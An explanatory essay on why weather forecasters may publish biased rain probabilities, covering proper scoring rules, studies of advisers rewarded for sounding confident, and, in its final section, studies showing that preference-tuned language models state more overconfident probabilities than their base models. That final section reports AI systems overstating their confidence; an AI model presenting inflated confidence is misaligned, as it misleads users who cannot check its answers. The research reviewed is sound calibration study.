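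The company's same-day forecasts included 4,316 of 0%, 2,469 of 10% and 4,930 of 20%. This pattern is some evidence that its forecasting tool could not distinguish small chances well. Such a tool might well produce too few forecasts of 10%, while a forecaster who could distinguish small chances would have little reason to avoid that number.

People rarely changed anything beyond the sixth day, yet the eight-day forecasts had the same mean error as the same-day ones, +0.052. The computer's seven-day forecasts were slightly too dry, at −0.015. A mean error of +0.052 can therefore arise without any forecaster trying to please viewers. However, the eight-day errors took a different form from the same-day ones, and arose largely because the computer gave a 60% chance almost a quarter of the time.

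This doesn't entirely clear the company. Someone designed the tool, someone kept using it, and a manager who expected an unbiased forecast to cause trouble had little reason to fix it quickly. But leaving a convenient error in place is different from altering each forecast to please an audience.

### A larger record, with smaller errors

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, using 12.8 million forecasts for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. It covered the Weather Channel, the National Weather Service and CustomWeather, a San Francisco company that supplies forecasts to media, energy and travel businesses. Eric Floehr, the second author, founded the forecast-checking company ForecastWatch and was one of Silver's sources.

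The table gives the mean error of next-day forecasts in percentage points. A plus sign means the forecasts were too wet. The first row comes from the earlier study.

| Provider and period | October–March | April–September |
|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel, 2004–06 | +1.4 | +6.4 |
| Weather Channel, 2008–10 | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| National Weather Service, 2008–10 | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| CustomWeather, 2008–10 | −3.0 | −6.4 |

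In the first study, the Weather Channel's next-day forecasts greatly overstated the chance of rain in summer. In the second, the summer error had almost disappeared and the winter error had grown. The two studies cover different places, which may explain part of the change. But people picnic mostly in summer, so a consistent policy of overstating rain to protect picnics should not have produced a larger bias in winter.

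The Weather Channel's bias also changed direction with lead time. In 2008–10 its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too dry in both seasons, by 2 to 5 points. At eight and nine days they were too wet again. Averaged over all nine days, they were about one point too dry. "Wet bias" therefore describes only some of the company's forecasts in some periods.

The comparison with the National Weather Service needs care because the agency did not display a 0% chance of rain and usually did not display 10% either. Bickel and colleagues counted a missing figure as 0% because they thought most users would read it that way. Some of those blanks stood for a 10% chance, so part of the agency's dry bias comes from these omissions. They don't explain all of it, because the agency's next-day forecasts between 40% and 80% were also too low. Adding five points to each would have improved their calibration.

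Silver's praise for the agency holds up on the point that mattered for his contrast. Bickel and colleagues found that its next-day 20% and 30% forecasts were very close to the observed frequencies. Most of the agency's probabilities failed their calibration test, but with about a quarter of a million forecasts per season, even a small error is enough to fail. The agency was also more skilful than the Weather Channel, with next-day skill of 47% against 42% in the cool season and 36% against 33% in the warm season. The researchers concluded that in most cases the Weather Channel added no skill to the government's free forecasts.

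The evidence is weaker for Silver's claim that forecasts get wetter as they move away from the government's data. Forecasts from CustomWeather, a private company, were too dry at every lead time, and its next-day summer forecasts had the largest mean error in the dataset. A defender of Silver could reply that CustomWeather doesn't count because it sells mainly to other businesses, not consumers. ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) reports that Floehr found the Weather Channel and AccuWeather both gave too high a chance of rain, which supports Silver on two large consumer brands. But neither of the two published studies covers AccuWeather, and ForecastWatch defines wet bias as a "deliberate exaggeration", which assumes the motive that is in dispute.

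In the second study, Bickel and colleagues did not examine same-day forecasts, so they neither confirmed nor overturned the best-known finding, that it rained only 5.5% of the time when the forecast chance was 20%. They did find that the Weather Channel's next-day forecasts could be too low for high chances of rain, since it rained 84% of the time when the forecast was 70%.

### The missing 50%

The clearest evidence of intent is how rarely the Weather Channel forecast a 50% chance. In the 2004–06 record, its eight-day forecasts gave 50% only 95 times, compared with 1,255 times for 40% and 4,082 for 60%. Bickel and Kim wrote in 2008 that the company "appears" to avoid 50%. In 2011, Bickel and colleagues called the behaviour intentional and explained that the company believed users would take 50% to mean that the forecaster did not know, since there are only two possible outcomes.

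Rain fell in about 21% of the forecast periods, so a 50% chance of rain was more than double the base rate and therefore a strong forecast. The company avoided giving it because of how it expected people to react, which made its forecasts less accurate.

This is a documented case of a weather service adjusting its probabilities to suit an audience, but it is narrower than Silver's version suggests. He wrote that commercial forecasters would "flip a coin" and move a 50% forecast up to 60% or down to 40%. In 2004–06 the Weather Channel's same-day forecasts included 909 of 50%, more than either 40% (799) or 60% (602), so it was not avoiding 50% at short range. The shortage of 50% forecasts appeared as the lead time grew, and it was greatest in the forecasts that people rarely adjusted. The preference seems to have been built into the software or its rules, and the human forecasters mostly did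 not follow it for the day ahead.

Choosing between 40% and 60% by coin toss does not explain the long-range counts either. If half of the unwanted 50% forecasts had gone each way, 60% should not have been more than three times as common as 40%, because high chances of rain are normally rarer than middling ones. A dislike of looking ignorant explains why there were so few 50% forecasts, but not why there were so many 60% forecasts. Bickel and Kim found that so many 60% forecasts were impossible to justify at that range. Whatever chance of rain the Weather Channel forecast for nine days ahead, rain followed between 12% and 32% of the time.

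### Local television

Silver's account extends to local stations, where the evidence is thinner and does not all point the same way.

*Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) covers forecasts recorded in Oklahoma City from January 1994 to March 1995. Only two of the city's media sources gave numerical chances of rain for the week ahead. The others used phrases such as "kind of crummy", which the researchers could not score. Both numerical sources had a dry bias. Across all seven lead times combined, it rained on about 12% of the days they had given no chance of rain.

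Rain after a 0% forecast became much more common with lead time, which the pooled figure doesn't show. One day ahead, it rained after 3% to 4% of 0% forecasts. Seven days ahead, it rained after 20% of them, almost as often as on an average day. One of the two sources gave a 0% chance in 140 of its seven-day forecasts and a 20% chance in 117, and rain was about equally common after both. As the days became harder to predict, the two sources mostly moved their forecasts towards zero instead of the base rate, and the other source gave a 0% chance in nearly three-quarters of its seven-day forecasts.

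The dry bias in Oklahoma City is the opposite of what we would expect if viewers punish surprise rain above all. Brooks and colleagues could only guess at the reasons for it. The stations might never have checked their own forecasts, or they might have thought that the public wanted something other than the most accurate forecast, or that their forecasts were useful even if inaccurate. The researchers also wondered whether the stations cared more about ratings than accuracy. Viewers may like hearing a confident "no rain" for next weekend, so audience pressure could conceivably push a forecast in either direction, depending on which reaction the forecaster has in mind. But because audience pressure could explain either a wet bias or a dry one, attributing a bias to it requires independent evidence about motive, and there is none for Oklahoma City.

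The other local evidence comes from Kansas City. Silver uses it for his claim that when television forecasters there gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time. According to the public-radio distributor PRI, the study began when a fifth-grader named Stefanie Eggleston had to record a week's weather at her home in northwest Missouri for homework. She and her father, J. D. Eggleston, decided to record the 10 p.m. forecasts of the local stations and the forecasts of the National Weather Service for seven months.

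The *Freakonomics* blog of the *New York Times* published the results in April 2008. A storm-chasers' forum thread, *Freakonomics NY Times column evaluates forecasting performace of Kansas City TV stations*, quotes the main ones. The stations were right about rain roughly 85% of the time one day ahead and 73% seven days ahead, while someone who always said "no rain" would have been right 86.3% of the time.

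Critics replied within a day. *Frickin' Freakonomics* (2008), a post by a member of the American Meteorological Society, complained that the column did not explain its methods and asked whether the family had simply checked their own backyard. The post calls such a check meaningless because a rain forecast applies to a broad area. That goes too far, because the stated chance applies at any one point, so a single well-placed gauge is a fair test over enough days. *Freakonomics and Statistical Illiteracy* (2008), a post on an economics blog, objected that the study compared the forecasts with the weather but not with a simpler forecast. For rain, at least, the column did compare them with the simple rule of always predicting no rain.

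A better reason for caution is that counting forecasts as right or wrong turns each probability into a yes or a no, which discards the information needed to test calibration. The sample was also small. If 86.3% of days were dry, seven months contained only about 29 wet ones, so a station that was right on two-thirds of its 100% forecasts cannot have issued more than about 44 of them for any one lead time, and probably issued far fewer. Silver's figure may well be correct for those forecasts, and a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong a third of the time has a serious problem. But the figure is not enough to tell whether the problem was showmanship or poor judgement.

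### What anyone intended

The findings fall into three groups according to what is known about their causes.

| Finding | Cause | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel avoided 50% at long range | Belief that users would read it as ignorance | Documented intent |
| Rain after only 5.5% of Weather Channel's same-day 20% forecasts | Probably the editing tool, which the company may have been content to leave alone | Tool artefact, intent disputed |
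| CustomWeather's forecasts lost all skill from the seventh day | Chances of rain derived from predicted rainfall totals | Tool artefact |
| National Weather Service too dry | Unposted low probabilities explain part | Part artefact, part unexplained |
| Weather Channel's excess of 60% forecasts at long range | Unknown | Unexplained |
| Oklahoma City's dry bias | Unknown | Unexplained |
| Kansas City's failed 100% forecasts | Unknown | Unexplained |

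CustomWeather's bad forecasts clustered on certain numbers and avoided others, as the Weather Channel's did, but its founder, Geoff Flint, gave a cause unrelated to customers. When Bickel and colleagues told him about the problem, he said that the company's data beyond the first week contained no usable probabilities, so it had to derive them from rainfall totals, and that the method needed improvement. An odd pattern in the numbers is therefore poor evidence of a motive unless someone at the company explains it.

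Rose is a source for both competing explanations of the low-end wet bias. Rose helped Bickel and Kim understand the editing process that they came to suspect, and later made the remark to Silver about zero bias. The explanations are compatible, since a tool could have produced the excess while managers saw a commercial reason to tolerate it. The remark is good evidence that a senior person thought an unbiased forecast would be bad for business, but it does not show that anyone at the company believed the chance of rain was 5% and published 20%, as the popular version claims. Silver's report that the company admitted to acting deliberately deserves some weight, but the only admission he quotes is Rose's, which does not explain how the bias got into the numbers.

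People in the industry have spoken more directly about pressure in newsrooms, though mostly in connection with storms and long-range forecasts. In 2016 the CNN meteorologist Chad Myers said that local news directors often tell forecasters to hype a storm to attract viewers, according to MPR News' *CNN* (2016). Paul Deanno, then chief meteorologist at a Miami station, described "immense pressure from management" in Next TV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?*, a 2007 trade report. Raymond Ban, a Weather Channel executive, told the same reporter that the industry was in many ways "pretending to know things that we don't know".

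The report also describes a Boston station that cut its forecast from five days to four, partly because its chief meteorologist had more confidence in the shorter one. Viewers called to ask where the fifth day had gone, and the station put it back. The calls changed how far ahead the station forecast, but no one has shown that they changed the chance of rain it gave.

Audiences can also push forecasters towards accuracy. Restaurant owners in Providence, Rhode Island, compared local snow forecasts with the snow that fell and took the results to the stations, along with an estimate of the business they had lost. Their organizer told Next TV that the forecasts became more realistic afterwards. In Los Angeles, KNBC advertises a certificate from WeatheRate for the most accurate four-day forecasts in Southern California, and its marketing chief told TVNewsCheck that viewers care about accuracy.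 A certificate gives a station a reason to avoid large errors, but not necessarily to make sure that it rains on 20% of the days when it forecasts a 20% chance of rain.

This evidence is a weak guide to what commercial services do now. In KSHB's *Threading the weather needle*, a Kansas City forecaster describes the job as "balancing people's wants, needs and expectations", but the remark concerns snow totals and is not a measurement of bias. The measurements from the two national studies stop in October 2010. The Weather Channel's summer bias had already shrunk sharply within a few years by then, so there is no good reason to assume that rain still follows its 20% forecasts only 5% of the time, or that it now follows them 20% of the time. Anyone can check with Bickel and Kim's method, which requires only a nearby rain gauge, a script to save each day's forecasts and about a year of data.

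## Why would an audience reward a wrong probability?

A forecaster could publish a probability they don't believe to avoid blame for spoiled picnics, to raise ratings, or to avoid looking ignorant. In each case, the audience judges forecasts by some rule other than accuracy. Audiences don't write their rules down, but we can assume a rule, work out which forecasts would do best under it, and compare the result with real forecast records and with experiments on how people judge advisers.

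### Why honesty gets the best Brier score

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p and publishes r. The day's Brier score will be (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it stays dry, and lower is better. The forecaster's expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term, p(1 − p), does not contain r, so the forecaster cannot change it by publishing a different number. The term (r − p)² is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. The best report is therefore the honest one, r = p, which makes the Brier score proper.

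In the same line, the penalty for dishonesty is the square of the difference between the reported probability and the forecaster's belief. A forecaster who believes 5% but publishes 20% adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the expected score. This penalty is small enough that a modest reward from the audience could outweigh it.

Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) trace the idea of a proper score back at least to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. A year earlier, Murphy and Epstein had written about hedging, and one of the rules they considered, absolute error, easily encourages it. If r is the forecast probability of rain, the penalty is r on a dry day and 1 − r on a wet one. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 20% has an expected penalty of 0.32 for reporting 20%, but only 0.20 for reporting 0%. For a forecaster who believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is p + r(1 − 2p), so the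 best report is 0% for any belief below 50% and 100% for any belief above it. A weather office that rewarded staff for a low average error would teach them to replace their probabilities with 0% or 100%, even if nobody there wanted them to sound sure.

### Unequal blame

Models A and B below illustrate what two simple kinds of audience would reward. They are not estimates of how real viewers behave.

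Model A puts Silver's picnic explanation into numbers. The audience charges the forecaster a(1 − r)² when it rains and b·r² when it stays dry, and a is larger than b because surprise rain annoys people more than a surprise dry day. The forecaster expects to pay

ap(1 − r)² + b(1 − p)r²

This is lowest where its slope is zero, at ap(1 − r) = b(1 − p)r, which gives

r = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

The formula is easier to read in odds (the chance of rain divided by the chance of no rain). The best report is the forecaster's odds multiplied by a/b. If a/b is 4.75, a belief of 5% (odds of 1 to 19) becomes a report of 20% (odds of 1 to 4), which matches the best-known claim about the Weather Channel. But the same multiplier also turns 20% into 54% and 60% into 88%. The distortion is greatest for a belief of 31%, which becomes 69%.

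The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. With about 800 forecasts of 40%, that means it rained after roughly 35% to 45% of them. Under Model A, it would have rained after only 12%. Constant unequal blame therefore does not fit the record. A forecaster would raise 5% to 20% but leave 60% alone only if the audience's blame ratio were nearly five for low forecasts and one for middling ones.

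Blame could plausibly vary in that way because viewers may hear "10%" as "no rain" and feel misled when they get wet, whereas those who heard "40%" know they had a warning. Suppose, again as an illustration, that viewers treat any forecast below 20% as a promise of dry weather, and that the forecaster receives a penalty of 0.5, on top of the Brier score, whenever it rains after such a forecast. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 10% and says so has an expected penalty of 0.05. Saying 20% instead avoids the penalty and adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score. The forecaster's best policy is to publish 20% for every belief between about 5% and 20%, and to report all other beliefs honestly.

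This predicts few forecasts of 10%, many of 20%, and good calibration further up, which roughly matches the Weather Channel's same-day record, but the fit is imperfect. Bickel and Kim found that the 30% forecasts were miscalibrated too, and that in the warm months the company overstated the chance of rain in all its forecasts below 50%. It also rained after only 5.5% of the 20% forecasts, which is less often than a mixture of beliefs from 5% to 20% would normally produce. And the company's editing tool could have produced a similar pattern even if nobody was thinking about viewers. The published forecasts can't show which explanation is right, but the computer's drafts from before the forecasters edited them might, if anyone kept them.

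A forecaster who raises 10% to 20% because viewers would otherwise ignore the chance of rain is still hedging by Murphy's definition, although the forecaster may be trying to convey a true belief. If viewers learn that 20% usually means dry, they will start to hear that as "no rain" too, and the forecaster will have to say 30%.

### A bonus for sounding sure

In April 1997, the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota, would crest at 49 feet. The levees could hold back 52 feet. Based on the agency's past errors, there was about a 35% chance that the water would top them, but it published only the 49-foot figure. The river reached 54 feet, and the flood damaged or destroyed more than three-quarters of the city's homes. According to the article by Silver that Curry excerpts, the forecasters later told researchers they had feared that the public would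 lose confidence in the forecast if they conveyed any uncertainty. Silver praises the agency for its honest rain probabilities, but in this case worry about the audience led it to convey too much certainty.

In Model B, the audience rewards accuracy but also pays for confidence. The forecaster receives the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better, plus λ times the confidence they state. Their expected reward is

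−(r − p)² − p(1 − p) + λr

The slope is zero at r = p + λ/2, so the best report is the honest one plus a constant, capped at 100%. If λ is 0.3, the forecaster adds 15 percentage points. A belief of 5% becomes 20%, 60% becomes 75%, and any belief of 85% or more becomes 100%.

At this setting, Models A and B convert a belief of 5% into the same published probability. Their outputs also happen to match at 80%, but differ in between. The table shows how often the event would occur after each published probability if the forecaster's own beliefs were perfectly calibrated.

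| Published probability | Frequency under Model A (a/b = 4.75) | Frequency under Model B (λ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 12% | 25% |
| 60% | 24% | 45% |
| 80% | 46% | 65% |
| 95% | 80% | 80% |

On a reliability diagram, Model A produces a curve that sags below the diagonal and meets it at 0% and 100%, while Model B produces a straight line 15 points below the diagonal. Model B's line starts at 15%, the lowest probability the forecaster publishes, and ends in a cluster of forecasts at 100%, where the event happens between 85% and 100% of the time. An auditor who looked only at forecasts of 20% and 95% could not tell the two audiences apart.

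Recalibration would undo all of Model A's skew, because each belief has a different published number. It would also undo Model B's skew, except in the cluster at 100%, because beliefs of 86% and 99% are both published as 100%.

Model B as written suits an adviser who vouches for a single claim, such as "this stock will rise" or "this answer is correct", but a rain forecaster can sound sure in either direction. If the audience rewards the stated probability of whichever outcome the forecaster thinks more likely, the forecaster does best by reporting a probability further from 50% than their actual belief. With λ at 0.2, they would never report a probability between 40% and 60%, and could report a belief of exactly 50% as either 40% or 60%. That resembles the Weather Channel's avoidance of 50% at long range. But the forecaster would also report a belief of 30% as 20%, so rain would follow the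 20% forecasts too often, the opposite of a wet bias. An audience's preference for sure-sounding forecasts might therefore explain the missing 50% forecasts, but it can't explain the wet bias.

### Do people prefer advisers who sound sure?

The best-known experiments on this question are the three in Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). College students compared two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the chance that various stocks would go up. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other agreed about the direction of every stock but was about 15 points more confident, for example saying 80% where the first said 65%. Both advisers were right about the direction of the same 18 of the 24 stocks.

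Two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). They also thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment each adviser's confidence partly influenced how many calls they thought the adviser had got right. Price and Stone concluded that people use a "confidence heuristic", a rule of thumb that more confident advisers know more and are more often right.

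A simpler explanation is that the students judged the advisers one stock at a time. Suppose one adviser always says 75% and the other always says 90%, and both are right about 18 stocks out of 24. The first has the better (lower) Brier score, at 0.188 against 0.210. But the second was closer to the truth on 18 of the 24 stocks, and has the smaller average absolute error, at 0.30 against 0.375. Someone who checks after each result which adviser was nearer will pick the overconfident one, even if they don't care about confidence itself. Price and Stone also raised the possibility that participants found the extreme judgements easier to tell apart. If the students judged stock by stock, they were applying an improper scoring rule, much like the absolute error rule of 1967.

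Competition can have the same effect even when the score is proper. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler (Murphy's co-author from the 1970s) modelled forecasters whose reward depends on how their rivals do. They concluded, in LeCompte's summary, that such forecasters will rationally state extreme probabilities. For example, two forecasters might both believe an event has a 70% chance and compete for a prize that goes to the better Brier score. If one publishes 70%, the other can publish 71% and win whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The first then has a reason to go to 72%.

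Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, tested the effect of competition using real people as both advisers and customers. In their first experiment, several advisers competed to sell advice to customers, and in the second, each adviser had just one customer. Advisers were overconfident in both experiments, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. In a third experiment, competition still increased overconfidence when some advisers were better than others.

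*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press account reposted by Crossing Wall Street, describes how this developed over repeated rounds. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers responded by giving increasingly precise answers. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or reject a single adviser. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. Moore added that following the most confident person is often sensible, since precision and expertise tend to go together, but the heuristic goes wrong when advisers know about it.

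Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite several studies suggesting that advisers may knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, 120 people saw a grid of black and white squares indicating where a coin was hidden, then advised a client who could not see the grid. The share of squares of each colour gave the exact probability, so the researchers could compare each adviser's evidence with the confidence they reported. Rainfall records do not allow this comparison between a forecaster's judgement and the forecast they report. Advisers overstated their evidence on average, and did so more when the client was ignoring them than when the client had chosen them.

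Whether audiences object to probabilities themselves is less clear. Gaertig and Simmons had participants rate advisers who varied separately in how confident they sounded and in how certain their advice was. Some advice was a plain probability, such as a 57% chance of a win for the Chicago Cubs. As Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* explains, people preferred the confident advisers but did not rate advice lower simply because it was uncertain. This suggests that a forecaster could say "57%" in a firm voice without being rated lower for it. The bonus in Model B may then depend more on an adviser's manner than on the number, in which case an audit of numbers would miss part of the effect.

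People also differ in how they read confidence. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who do well on a test of resisting answers that seem obvious but are wrong tend to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation looks very predictable. Those who do badly take it as a sign of expertise. Yet Price and Stone had found some evidence that people who enjoy thinking hard were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. The two traits are different, but together the results are a reason not to assume that a more thoughtful audience would remove the problem.

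### When errors come to light

Confidence can also reduce credibility. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on courtroom testimony, which Jarrett describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted doubt, and in half the versions turned out to have made a mistake about a time. Readers believed the confident witness more than the doubtful one when there was no mistake, but less when there was one.

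In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident witness at first, but switched to the less confident one after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. A follow-up by Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) led to the view that people presume an informant is well calibrated until they get evidence of the informant's calibration, and then go by that evidence.

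Students kept trusting an overconfident stock-picker who was wrong six times, yet readers lost trust in a confident witness after one mistake. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tried to explain such conflicting results by varying how easily people could learn whether an adviser was right. Their participants, nearly all students, estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then named a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be correct, and the participants could revise their estimates. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a $100 prize. Confident advisers stated an average probability of 95%, and unsure advisers 30%. Half of each kind were right about five photographs in a row, and the other half were wrong about all five.

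In the first experiment, 184 participants saw the true weight after each photograph. They rated confident advisers as more credible than unsure ones when the advisers were right (4.00 against 3.67 on a five-point scale), but less credible when the advisers were wrong (2.23 against 2.84).

The second experiment, with 377 participants, varied the feedback. Some participants learned for free how accurate the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph. The table shows how far they moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, where 100% means they fully adopted the advice.

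| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

When feedback was free, participants followed advisers based on their accuracy, and the difference between confident and unsure advisers was small enough to be chance. Without feedback, confidence had a large effect, and participants could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. Offering feedback for sale did not help much, because participants bought it only about 22% of the time. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one, even though the confident advisers most needed checking.

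When participants could buy feedback, they rated confident and unsure advisers as similarly credible but still followed the confident ones more. A survey of people's trust in confident forecasters could therefore understate how much that confidence sways them.

These results suggest that audiences punish overconfidence when they see outcomes and reward it when they don't. However, the advisers whose errors were revealed in this experiment were 95% sure and wrong five times in a row, which anyone would notice. Price and Stone's students also saw outcomes, but their adviser was much less overconfident. Sah and colleagues suggest that the adviser may not have been overconfident enough for the students to notice, and that the students had little incentive to pay attention. An adviser who was right 90% of the time would miss six or more stocks out of 24 only about 3% of the time, so a careful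 count would have raised suspicion, but few people keep count.

Attention also affects whom people believe. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two witnesses who had each been right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when right. Adults later believed the better-calibrated witness, but five- and six-year-olds and adults distracted by another task believed the one who was always confident.

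Overconfidence may lose less trust when people show it in their manner than when they put it into words, because a firm voice can't turn out wrong the way a number can. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared confidence expressed verbally with confidence expressed in other ways. In Mendoza College of Business' *Research* (2018), Meikle reports that overconfident candidates who expressed their confidence nonverbally remained the most trusted even after observers learned the truth.

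Weather audiences see outcomes every day, and Sah and colleagues give meteorologists as an example of advisers whose overconfidence should backfire. But some errors are much easier to see than others. Rain after a forecast of 0% is an obvious failure. A dry day after a forecast of 20% looks fine whether the true chance was 20% or 5%, and a viewer would need to record dozens of such days to tell the difference. Forecasters therefore have reason to avoid sounding sure of dry weather and little reason to worry about overstating small chances of rain. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts err in that direction. This does not explain the Kansas City stations whose 100% forecasts reportedly failed a third of the time, since viewers could easily see those failures.

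An audience that never learns the outcome can judge an adviser only by the adviser's manner and its own knowledge. Investors may wait years to find out whether a recommendation was sound, and by then they may have forgotten how sure the adviser was. Sah and colleagues' participants who got no feedback went 93% of the way towards a confident adviser, whether or not the adviser was right. Someone comparing two chatbot answers on a subject they can't check is in much the same position.

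## Are tuned language models more overconfident than the models they came from?

If preference training rewards confidence, the finished assistant should be more confident than the base model it came from. Researchers can test this by asking both models the same questions. Here, a "tuned" model is one that has been through all of its developer's training stages, so a difference from the base model shows that tuning changed its confidence, but not which stage was responsible.

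### The first measurements

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on multiple-choice questions in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They recorded the token probability each model gave to each lettered option. The largest models were well calibrated as long as the prompt listed the options. Calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which the models were biased against choosing.

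In a quick extra experiment, the researchers tested versions of the same models that had been through RLHF. These looked badly calibrated, which didn't surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward. Adjusting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the probabilities on three different tests. This adjustment raises each option's probability to the power of 1/2.5, or 0.4, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, the adjusted probabilities are about 68% for the first and 11% for each of the others.

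These models' probabilities were too extreme, like those of the exaggerating rain forecaster, but a reader could adjust them to correct the error. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might make calibration worse in ways that no such adjustment could fix.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two reliability diagrams for the same part of MMLU, a test of four-option questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. One shows the base model, which OpenAI called highly calibrated. The other shows the model after tuning, which OpenAI said "hurts calibration significantly". The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so tuning had not made the model less able.

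Both results concern token probabilities, which people who use a chatbot never see. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tuned models are better calibrated when they state a percentage. The researchers put about 2,800 questions from three tests to five tuned models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. Many companies did not release token probabilities, so they estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appeared.

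GPT-4's stated percentages were better calibrated than its estimated token probabilities on all three tests. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 7.8 points to 2.4 on TriviaQA (general knowledge), from 21.9 to 20.1 on SciQ (science exams), and from 44.5 to 35.0 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. When the researchers asked for four guesses, each with its own probability, the error fell further on SciQ, to 5.6, and on TruthfulQA, to 19.8. Phrases such as "almost certain" worked about as well as numbers, once the researchers converted them using a survey of what 123 people took them to mean. But Claude 1's stated percentages were less well calibrated than its estimated token probabilities on both SciQ and TruthfulQA.

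Tian and colleagues compared two signals from the same tuned models and didn't ask any base model to state a percentage, so we can't tell from their result whether tuning made stated confidence better or worse.

### Six models before and after tuning

Earlier comparisons had another weakness. Researchers ran the tuned models in the chat format, a template that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant, but ran the base models on plain text. Any difference could therefore have come from the format rather than the tuning. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated these effects by testing tuned models both in the chat format and on plain text. They used two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, six models in all, each released in both base and tuned versions.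 The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters.

The table gives the ECE of token probabilities on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
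| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Tuning raised the error in all six models, by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the chat format. Even so, the models' probabilities became a poorer guide to when they were right, and the average Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.232.

An ECE has no sign, but here the direction is fairly clear. In the chat format, the tuned Gemma 3 (4B) was right 58.1% of the time and had an ECE of 42.1 points. Those figures add up to about 100%, which is what we would expect from a model that puts nearly 100% on every answer it chooses. (The paper describes this ECE as covering all four options. On that measure, a model with the same accuracy that always put 100% on one option would have an error of only about 21 points, so the published figures probably cover the chosen answer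 alone.)

The effect varied widely around the average. Tuning alone worsened calibration by 2.2 points in Llama 3.1 (70B) and by 32.2 points in Gemma 3 (4B), and in each family the effect was larger in the smaller model. Calibration got worse under all three developers' training recipes, which is good evidence that the effect is common, but these results are poor evidence of how large it would be in a model outside these six.

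### When the models state a percentage

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then proposed each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was, from 0% to 100%, that that option was correct. Only one option in four is right, so a calibrated model's confidence would average 25%. A model that gave 100% every time would have an ECE of 75 points.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat, answer shown as the model's | Tuned, chat, answer shown as the user's |
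|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 34.8 | 64.9 | 51.3 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 17.3 | 21.4 | 41.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 45.4 | 58.5 | 65.4 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 40.4 | 58.4 | 67.6 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 45.6 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 52.1 | 54.7 | 67.7 | 36.2 |
| Average | 39.3 | 54.9 | 60.8 | 42.9 |

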